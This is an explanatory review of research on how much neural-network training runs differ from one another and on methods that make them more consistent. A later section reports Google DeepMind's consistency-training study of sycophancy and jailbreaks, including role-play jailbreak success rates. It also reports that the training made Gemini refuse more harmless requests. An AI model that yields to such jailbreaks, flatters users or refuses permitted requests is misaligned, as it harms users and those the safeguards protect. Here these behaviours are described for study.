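| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens stay about equally likely | Stays the same |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | To use the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | To use the preceding text better | Falls slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

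The models' predictions improved throughout training, but from step 256 to step 2,000 the copies also became less consistent with each other, because each began to use context in its own way. In the last phase, the larger models improved on both measures, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Whether consistency rises or falls as performance improves can therefore depend on the stage of training.

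The copies agreed best on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they ended further apart on rare tokens than they began. These results come from only 4,662 tokens of English text. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that the gradual increase in step size at the start of training may have influenced the early phases.

### Fine-tuning

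Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular task. It takes far less computation than training from scratch, so it is easier to repeat. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The table shows six of those tasks. The third column is the standard deviation of accuracy across the five runs, and churn is the average over all pairs of runs.

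| Task | Average accuracy | Spread between seeds (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 4.0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 79.0% | 12.21 | 23.8% |
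| COPA (causes and effects) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32.4% |

On QQP, two runs disagreed on one case in 25, even though accuracy barely changed with the seed. The very large spreads at the bottom of the table may simply be due to failed runs. Four runs with 85% accuracy and one failed run with 55% would have an average of 79% and a standard deviation of 12 points, almost exactly the figures for MultiRC.

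Zhou and colleagues use another task, MRPC, to illustrate the difference between totals and individual answers, but their figures for it can't be right. They report an average accuracy of 90.3% but say two runs were both correct on only 52.3% of cases. As with models A and B earlier, two models this accurate must both be right on at least about 80% of cases. The figures in the table pass this kind of check.

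Fine-tuning runs can also vary by more than the uncertainty researchers usually report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared training recipes on a test of 1,000 questions, for which the usual margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. When the researchers changed only the seed, results varied between runs by roughly twice that margin, so some of the differences they had attributed to recipes were too small to measure.

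In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three random seeds each and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For some biases, the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Models that shared their original training still had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data.

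The seed used in the original training can matter too. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares copies of BERT, an earlier language model, that were trained from different seeds and then fine-tuned five times each. The copies' average scores on a test of gender bias had a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice the 0.05 that variation in fine-tuning would explain.

### Earlier experiments with artificial data and images

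Before these studies of language models, Snapp and Shamir (2021) found the same pattern in much simpler networks in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*. They created examples with 32 yes-or-no features, where a weighted sum of the features determined the probability of each label. For each setting, they trained 16 pairs of models, using the same set of about 67 million examples for both models in a pair.

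Their simplest network had one hidden unit. It added up the weighted features, applied a function to the sum and multiplied the result by another weight. If the function leaves the sum unchanged, reversing the signs of all these weights does not change any prediction, as with the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the earlier example. Some pairs of networks did end up with opposite signs. With this function, predictions from a pair with different starting weights differed by roughly 0.01% of the true probability. The difference rose to roughly 1% with ReLU, a common nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero. In both cases, the models in a pair were equally accurate.

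More data does not remove all such differences. When Snapp and Shamir shuffled the examples heavily, even models without a hidden unit differed. These models have a single best solution that they had not fully reached, and they moved closer together as training continued. More examples reduced the differences between networks with a hidden unit much less, because those networks can settle on different solutions that are about equally good.

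Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared how pairs of image classifiers labelled blends of photographs. They generated 2,500 blends from each of 500 sets of three CIFAR-10 photographs, and used five training runs of each type of network. Pairs of ResNet-18, a standard image network, agreed on about 84% of the blends. This is a harsher test than measuring churn on real photographs, because many blends lie near a boundary between classes.

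More accurate types of network were not always more consistent. With the same training method, an MLP-Mixer had 82% accuracy on test photographs and an agreement score of 67%, while a small vision transformer scored about 75% on both.

Retrained networks also differed most at an intermediate number of parameters when Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 and gave a fifth of the training images wrong labels. Very narrow networks divided input space into a few simple regions, which were similar across seeds. At the width where a network could only just memorise its training data, the regions broke into fragments that changed from run to run, and test error peaked. In still wider networks, error fell and the regions became reproducible again. Widening a network beyond that point would therefore improve both consistency and accuracy, but would require more computation.

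Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, trained three types of image network ten times per setting and counted how often the runs disagreed on 100,000 artificial images. Settings with higher test accuracy generally had less disagreement, and more training data improved both. Adversarial training made both worse, so in this experiment training for consistency under altered inputs reduced consistency between runs.

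### 60,000 runs of one network

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, asked whether some random seeds produce better networks or only ones that score higher by chance. He trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. At the longest length, 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

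If some seeds produced better networks, those networks should also do well on other images. Jordan split the test images into two halves and found that the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. Training many times and keeping the run with the best test score would therefore have been almost useless.

A fully trained network's errors on different test images are almost independent of each other across training runs. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

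Jordan used this to separate luck from quality. If a share εᵢ of the runs is wrong on image i and all errors are independent, the variance of the test error over n images is

(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all images

For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, slightly less than the observed 0.149. The excess comes from differences in the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on the whole range of images from which the test set was drawn. Variances add, so the standard deviation of true accuracy is about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points. Jordan's more exact figure is 0.033. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points, so briefly trained networks differed much more in quality.

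Jordan also tested which source of randomness matters most. After 64 passes, changing only the starting parameters produced as much variation in accuracy as also changing the data order and the random alterations of the training images. In another test, he multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 passes. The resulting network's answers differed from the original's on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained with completely different seeds.

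### Why calibrated training produces variation

Some of this variation follows from calibration. The probability of an answer here is the share of training runs that give it. If 70% of runs label each image in some group a cat, calibration means that 70% of those images are cats. Earlier research had found that this is approximately true of neural networks.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a share q of runs says "yes" to a given input. Under calibration, the correct answer for such inputs is "yes" with probability q. A random run is wrong if it says "yes" when the answer is "no", or the reverse, so its chance of error is

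q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Whether a run is right on one fixed input varies between runs with a variance of q(1 − q), which is half the chance of error. With q at 0.7, the chance of error is 42% and the variance is 0.21. Averaging over n test inputs gives Jordan's theorem:

variance of test error = (error rate)/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) × (variance of true error rate)

The first term remains even if every run has exactly the same true accuracy. With an error rate of 4% and 10,000 test images, it is 0.04/20,000, or 0.000002. Its square root is about 0.0014, so the standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points, or about 14 errors around an average of 400.

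Jordan found that the formula very closely predicted the variation on 511 two-class tasks, each made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. For k classes, he proved only that the variance is at least the error rate divided by nk. With ten classes and the same error rate and test set, the standard deviation must be at least about 0.06 points.

The theorem covers only training procedures that are calibrated across runs, so it does not prove that consistency reduces accuracy. Suppose a developer saved one network with a 4% error rate and returned it for every seed. The variation would disappear and the error rate would still be 4%. Calibration would fail, because all runs would agree on every answer but be right only 96% of the time. The developer could also no longer use disagreement between runs to identify doubtful cases.

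In some of Jordan's experiments, accuracy and consistency improved together. The learning rate (the size of the training steps) that gave the highest average accuracy also gave the least variation. But accuracy alone did not determine the variation. Accuracy fell to about 87.5% whether Jordan removed four-fifths of the training data or the random alterations of the images, and the networks trained without alterations had 3.5 times as much variance as those trained on less data. Combining the predictions of the networks trained without alterations gave 91.2% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for those trained on less data.

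### When individual decisions matter

Variation between seeds is largely harmless to a lender who cares only about the total number of mistakes, since no seed is much better than another. Suppose two calibrated runs each decide 10,000 loan applications with an error rate of 4%. If a share q of runs would approve an applicant, calibration means that such applicants repay with probability q. A run is then wrong about such an applicant with probability 2q(1 − q), and two runs disagree with the same probability, so their expected churn equals their error rate. On average, both runs are wrong about the same 200 applicants, and each is also wrong about 200 whom the other gets right. The seed therefore changes the decision for about 400 applicants, although the two error totals typically differ by only about 20.

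The variation can harm those 400 people. If 70% of runs would approve an applicant and the lender happens to use one of the others, nothing in the application explains the refusal. Comparing several runs could show the lender that a case is doubtful, so that a person could review it. One run's answer alone would not show this, and any single model will make mistakes about these applicants, since they may often be borderline. Snapp and Shamir give a more serious example, in which two equally accurate models produce different diagnoses for the same patient.

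Even total accuracy can vary between runs on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on the usual test photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Fine-tuning can be unstable too. Over 1,000 runs each on MRPC, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.08 points for the larger version. For the larger version, trying several seeds and keeping the best run does produce a better model.

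### Few large models have a second copy

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models that differed only in their starting parameters. Each model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens. Averaged over training, the standard deviation of the models' scores was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, and 1.11 points on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems.

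They note that the spread between seeds is generally well below the 95% margin of error for a single model. But they are comparing one standard deviation with a margin almost two standard errors wide. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the spread between seeds was 0.87 points, while one standard error is about 0.55. Independent errors could not produce a spread larger than the standard error, so the errors on this test probably rose and fell together. This suggests that some seeds led to models that were better at these tasks or at answering in the required format. On HellaSwag the spread was less than half the standard error, so luck could explain all of it.

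Other experiments found that stability depends on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order stayed fixed, although HellaSwag was again relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%. In the same study, the effect of an extra stage of training on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed.

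Three runs give a poor estimate of the true spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to more than six times it. A few runs can also miss occasional failures. If one run in five goes wrong, as happened with the largest PolyPythias models, three runs will all succeed about half the time.

The main obstacle to more runs is money. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that training the original Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing. The developers decided to train one copy of each instead.

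As a result, the evidence comes only from models far weaker than current frontier models. The 7-billion-parameter models solved only 4% of the school mathematics problems in one test and did no better than guessing on the standard version of MMLU. Larger copies might agree more closely, since the larger models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied became similar again faster, and better models make fewer errors on which they could differ. Training might also fail more often for larger copies, as the only PolyPythias runs that went wrong were at the largest size. Today's chatbots also go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. None of these experiments repeats that whole sequence from the beginning, so they can't show whether the later stages make copies more or less alike.

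## Experiments that train models to be consistent and record the price

The most direct way to make two training runs agree is to remove all randomness from them. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did this with a small image network on CIFAR-10. On CPUs, using the same starting parameters and image order reduced churn from about 8% to zero, and accuracy stayed at about 92%. On GPUs, where rounding still varied, churn was 3.7%.

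This kind of agreement is fragile because the second run only repeats the first. In Jordan's experiments, changing one starting weight by 0.1% brought back almost all the churn. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods whose results agree even when the runs differ.

### Agreement between retrained networks

Averaging several networks reduces churn but requires more computation for every prediction. *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) describes codistillation, a way to get much of the benefit from a single network. Two networks with different starting parameters train at the same time. At first, each learns only from the labels. Later, each network's loss gets an extra term that grows as its predictions move away from the other's. After training, the developer keeps only one network. Codistillation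 moves each network's predictions towards the average of the two, which varies less from run to run than the predictions of a network trained alone.

Anil and colleagues tested codistillation on Criteo, a collection of about 43 million advertising records used to predict whether someone will click an ad. The probabilities from two ordinary networks differed by 0.029 on average. Codistillation reduced the difference by about 35%, to 0.019, and an ensemble of two networks reduced it to 0.022. Codistillation also improved the loss slightly, from 0.4480 to 0.4458, but the loss varied by about as much between repeats of the experiment.

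Bhojanapalli and colleagues changed how codistillation measures the difference between the two networks, and added a term that rewards confident predictions. A network's margin is the gap between its top two probabilities, and they had proved that two networks can give different answers only if their probabilities differ by more than the smaller of their margins. A network that gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49% changes its answer if the probability of "cat" falls by just over one point, whereas at 90% and 10% it would have to fall by more than 40 points. Training can therefore lower churn by bringing the networks' predictions closer together or by widening their margins.

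The table shows averages over ten runs, before and after using both techniques. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's separate churn figures for correctly and wrongly classified images.

| Data set | Accuracy | Churn | Both runs right | Both runs give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% → 94.6% | 5.7% → 4.2% | 91.5% → 92.8% | 2.8% → 3.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 73.3% → 76.5% | 26.8% → 17.1% | 64.9% → 71.0% | 8.3% → 11.9% |
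| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2% → 89.2% | 14.3% → 7.8% | 82.0% → 86.4% | 3.7% → 5.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% → 76.6% | 15.2% → 11.1% | 71.5% → 73.3% | 13.2% → 15.7% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 61.0% → 61.1% | 27.0% → 21.0% | 55.2% → 56.6% | 17.8% → 22.5% |

Churn fell on all five data sets, with no loss of accuracy on any of them. Better accuracy explains only part of the drop in churn. On ImageNet, for example, the networks made about 2% fewer errors but had 27% less churn.

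The new training also made separate runs agree more often on wrong answers. On CIFAR-100, nearly two-thirds of the extra agreement was on correct answers, but on iNaturalist more than three-quarters was on wrong ones. This makes errors harder to catch by comparing runs. On CIFAR-100, a second run disagreed with 69% of the first run's mistakes before the new training, but only 49% after it.

Most of these gains required extra computation, since training two networks takes twice as much. The reward for confidence needs no second network, but on its own it reduced ImageNet churn only from 15.2% to 14.9%. It also worsened calibration, increasing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7 to 6.2 percentage points. The experiments don't show how much an ordinary network would have improved with twice the computation.

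### Updating a model without breaking what worked

Ensembles reduce churn further, but they require training and running several networks instead of one. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, studied models that are retrained after a developer collects more data. They counted only harmful changes, meaning test examples that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. On CIFAR-10, ordinary retraining caused such a change on 6.4% of images. Training the new model partly to imitate the old one reduced this to 4.4%, and replacing one ensemble of seven networks with another reduced it to 2.2%. Adding more networks brought little further improvement. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, going from 7 networks to 17 reduced harmful changes from 5.5% to 5.0%.

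Adam and colleagues proposed keeping the old model running alongside the new one. In one version, the system uses the new model's answer only if the new model is more confident, both at the end of training and on average during it. Suppose that at the end of training, the old model approves a loan with 80% confidence and the new one refuses it with 70% confidence. The system keeps the approval. Adam and colleagues proved that if confidence is perfectly calibrated, choosing the more confident model is at least as accurate as using the new model alone.

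This version reduced harmful changes on CIFAR-10 to 2.0%, slightly better than the ensembles, while running two networks instead of seven. Adding a small network that learned to combine the two models' outputs reduced them to 0.6%. Neither version lost accuracy compared with ordinary retraining, but each prediction takes about twice the computation, and the experiments covered only a single update.

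### Gains without a second network

Some methods designed for other purposes reduce churn with little or no extra computation. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (Bahri and Jiang, 2021) compared several of them on six classification tasks, with five runs each. One of the best was mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples and blends their labels in the same proportions. For example, an image blended from 70% of a "3" and 30% of an "8" is labelled 70% "3" and 30% "8".

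On SVHN, mixup reduced churn from 14.6% to 9.6% and raised accuracy from 86.6% to 89.1%. That is most of the improvement that Bhojanapalli and colleagues got by training two networks together on the same task and with the same type of network. Mixup reduced churn on all six tasks and raised average accuracy on five, though some of the accuracy gains were tiny. The comparison may favour mixup. Bahri and Jiang left out the random alterations that developers usually apply to training images, and those alterations might provide some of the same benefit. They also chose each method's settings by test accuracy, whereas ordinary training had no such settings to choose.

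Other methods in the comparison did reduce accuracy. On a test of recognising fraudulent websites, a penalty on large outputs reduced churn from 2.3% to 1.5%, but accuracy fell from 96.3% to 95.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the same penalty reduced churn from 9.1% to 8.2% and accuracy from 89.0% to 86.9%.

In both cases the loss was avoidable. On Fashion-MNIST, mixup had a churn of 6.8% and an accuracy of 89.2%. On the website task, Bahri and Jiang's method had a churn of 1.0% and an accuracy of 96.7%. This method replaces part of each label with the average label of similar training examples, which it finds by first training a preliminary network.

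Changing the network itself can also help. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020), in *Smooth Activations and Reproducibility in Deep Networks*, argue that these jumps create many separate solutions and that small accidents early in training decide which one a run reaches. They replaced ReLU with SmeLU, which rounds off the corner:

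- 0 if x is at most −β
- (x + β)²/(4β) if x is between −β and β
- x if x is at least β

SmeLU's slope rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a range of width 2β. In 40 runs per setting on the Criteo data, each with new starting parameters and a new data order, the average relative difference between predictions was 36.3% with ReLU and 22.5% with SmeLU at β = 2.5. The AUC, which is the chance that a network ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one, rose from 0.781 with ReLU to 0.787 with SmeLU. The AUC also varied about twelve times as much between runs with ReLU as with SmeLU, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding occasional bad runs. SmeLU needs only simple arithmetic and no second network.

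Smoothness alone isn't enough. On the same data, Swish, another smooth function, did worse than ReLU on both measures. A very large β also makes the function almost a straight line over the range that matters, and a network built from straight lines is only a linear model. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) warns that such a model can be reproducible but unacceptably inaccurate. Increasing β from zero can therefore improve both measures at first, but after some point it improves reproducibility and reduces accuracy.

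The same follow-up reports that smoothing stops helping when runs start from very different parameters or shuffle the data too heavily. That is hard to reconcile with the Criteo results, where the improvement was larger when Shamir and colleagues varied both the starting parameters and the data order than when they fixed one of them.

### A loss designed for repeatable accuracy

In *Learning to be Reproducible*, Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues (2026) added two penalties to the usual loss to encourage consistency. One grows when the loss changes suddenly from one pass through the data to the next, and the other when a network gives very different scores to examples of the same class. They trained three types of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20 seeds each, and reported that the standard deviation of accuracy fell by 12% to 77%. Average accuracy rose or fell by at most half a percentage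 point.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. With 20 runs on each side, chance alone could easily produce a reduction of up to about 37%, and three of the six reductions are smaller than that. For one network on CIFAR-10, the main reported reduction was 42%, but when Ahmed and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 5, 10 or 15 from a pool of 20 trained models, the average spread within a group was only 9% to 15% smaller with the new loss. They also used test accuracy to choose the strength of the penalties.

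The method increased the spread by 12% to 15% for a larger network on CIFAR-100. The new loss takes little extra computation to run, but tuning it requires training many networks. The experiment did not measure churn, which can be high even when total scores barely vary.

### Resistance to altered images

Adversarial training makes the attack part of training. For each batch of images, the software calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. It usually repeats this several times, trimming any change that exceeds the permitted limit. Then it updates the network using the altered images and their original labels. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so adversarial training takes more computing time whether or not it lowers accuracy.

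Papers on robust networks usually report the networks' clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy an ordinary network would reach. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that figure for 186 adversarially trained networks published between 2018 and 2024. The table gives average accuracies and how many percentage points clean accuracy fell below each of four baselines.

| Task and permitted change | Clean | Robust | Below best ordinary network | Below median ordinary network | Below same or similar architecture | Below exactly the same architecture |
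|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total distance | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks can almost double depending on the baseline. On ImageNet, the best ordinary network has an accuracy of 91.0% and the median one 82.6%, so the same robust networks are either 17.9 or 9.5 points behind. A company that would otherwise use the best available network gives up 17.9 points. But many robust networks use older or smaller designs, which partly explains their lower accuracy. Comparing networks with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and number of layers and units, gives a better estimate of the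 effect of adversarial training itself. The average gap then ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points.

Of the 184 networks that Bunzel could match, 94 have only approximate matches, because he found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. For instance, he compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The larger network would probably be more accurate with ordinary training, so this match probably understates the accuracy gap.

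At least one match on CIFAR-100 seems to have the opposite problem, a baseline that is too high. The most robust network there has a clean accuracy of 75.1%, supposedly 20.2 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.3%. That is the accuracy *VanillaBench* gives for the same substitute network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, gets 80.8% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap only 5.6 points. If other networks share this baseline, the average gap of 17.5 points is too high. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches avoids the problem but comes from only ten networks.

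Even exact matches aren't controlled experiments, because different teams trained the networks with different methods. Some robust networks, including about a quarter of those in the first CIFAR-10 group, also had extra training data. That group's average is still close to the 7.9 points that Raghunathan and colleagues measured when they trained both kinds of network themselves.

The gap can also shrink. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, and their distance from the best ordinary network of the time fell from 25 points to less than 14. One robust ImageNet network beat the published accuracy of its exact ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8/255 per pixel, the robust system closest to the best ordinary network was 4.3 points behind. That system combines a robust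 classifier with an ordinary one, so here too extra computation seems to have recovered some accuracy.

### Language models under pressure from the prompt

A language model can answer a plain question correctly but get it wrong when the user hints at a preference. This tendency to agree with users is called sycophancy. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, for instance by framing the request as role-play. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures of consistency. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tested four of Google's openly available Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from May 2025.

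Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. It records the model's own answer to a plain prompt, then adds the user's hint or the jailbreak to the prompt and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway. The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model to have nearly the same internal activations for both prompts over the final part they share.

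Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching these internal numbers could work. They copied the numbers from the plain prompt into the smallest Gemma model while it processed the prompt with the hint. This raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training with ACT raised it to 64%.

Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well overall, and BCT did so without lowering accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. It raised the accuracy of the two largest Gemma models by about two standard errors, or roughly one percentage point. Using the model's own answers seems to have mattered, since models trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, had lower MMLU accuracy than those trained with BCT.

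But a model can resist a wrong suggestion and still be wrong. BCT trains a model to repeat its answer to the plain question whether or not that answer is correct, so a model that would have answered "C" learns to keep answering "C" even if the right answer is "A". If a model gets 60% of plain questions right, perfect consistency would give it 60% under pressure too. The sycophancy score counts only how often the model picks the user's wrong answer, so it also misses cases where the model switches to a different wrong answer. The models mostly learned to answer consistently, though the small rise in MMLU accuracy suggests that some also got slightly better at the questions, perhaps because they learned to ignore irrelevant details or became more used to multiple-choice tests.

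### Refusing harmless requests

The trade-off was much clearer with jailbreaks. On ClearHarm, one of two sets of harmful requests, BCT reduced the share of successful jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The researchers also tested the model on harmless requests that look harmful. The table gives averages over two tests of each kind.

| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
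|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT had virtually no effect on refusals of harmless requests, so the 88.3% answered after ACT is a rough guide to the share the model answered before training. On that basis, BCT made the model refuse about 13 more of every 100 harmless requests. This estimate is uncertain because the two tests contain only 191 requests in total. Ordinary users would see a smaller effect because few of their requests look harmful. The tests also checked only whether the model answered, so they would not detect any loss of quality in its answers.

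The choice of training examples probably explains much of this over-refusal. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken, to avoid teaching it to be consistently unsafe. Every example therefore taught it to refuse. A model could fit this data by ignoring the jailbreak, as intended, or by refusing more prompts that resemble one. If it answers a harmless question asked plainly but refuses the same question in a role-play, the training has made it less consistent on that question, even though it resists jailbreaks better.

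Some of the unnecessary refusals also came from how strictly the researchers trained the model. They selected the version with the best balance between blocking jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. Other settings of BCT blocked fewer jailbreaks but caused fewer unnecessary refusals. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data, as developers usually do, would reduce these refusals, but they left such requests out to compare the methods in isolation.

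In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered significantly more harmless requests after training on responses from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, than after training on its own responses. An alternative method, which also trains the model away from its current bad response, often blocked at least as many jailbreaks as BCT but caused more unnecessary refusals.

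## Experiments on sharpening a language model's answers

Developers also make language models more consistent unintentionally. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, usually raises pass@1, the rate of success on a single attempt. It often also makes repeated attempts at the same question more alike, so a model can become more reliable on one attempt but solve fewer problems when given many.

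In a typical training step, the model writes eight solutions to a problem and a program checks the answers. GRPO, a common algorithm, scores each solution by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, each correct solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of solutions with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

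Probabilities must add up to 1, so when one solution method becomes more likely, others become less likely. Training samples the model's usual methods most often, so it also rewards them most often. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct solution 92% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the parameters that all problems share, so the rare correct solution can disappear before training has rewarded it often enough to preserve it.

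### Two models with the same pass@1

Two models with the same pass@1 can perform very differently over many attempts, so they suit different uses. For example, model A might solve each problem on 60% of attempts, while model B solves 60% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.017 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

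A programmer with automatic tests should prefer A, because at least one of eight attempts will almost certainly pass. A can also be better when nobody can check the answers. On yes-or-no questions, taking the majority answer from nine attempts raises A's accuracy to 73% and leaves B's at 60%. But a company that runs the same task every night should prefer B. A trial run shows which tasks B can do, and B never fails on those, whereas A fails two nights in five on every task. For someone who asks one question once, the two models are equally good.

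Reinforcement learning tends to move a model from A towards B, but it usually also raises pass@1. Researchers disagree about whether this gain must come with a lower pass@k.

### When the base model overtakes the trained one

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 8 billion. They also tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on programming, and one with 7 billion on mathematical questions about images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems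 of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

With enough attempts, a model may guess the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in one set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved, and for 23 of the 25 the trained model solved. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

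The size of the loss depended on how long training lasted. The table shows results for one 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems from Omni-MATH and on the easier MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
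| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The choice of algorithm also mattered a little. Yue and colleagues tried five alternatives to GRPO, and the models trained with three of them slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems.

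The trained model's reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. Training had apparently made some correct solutions so unlikely that the added randomness was not enough to produce them.

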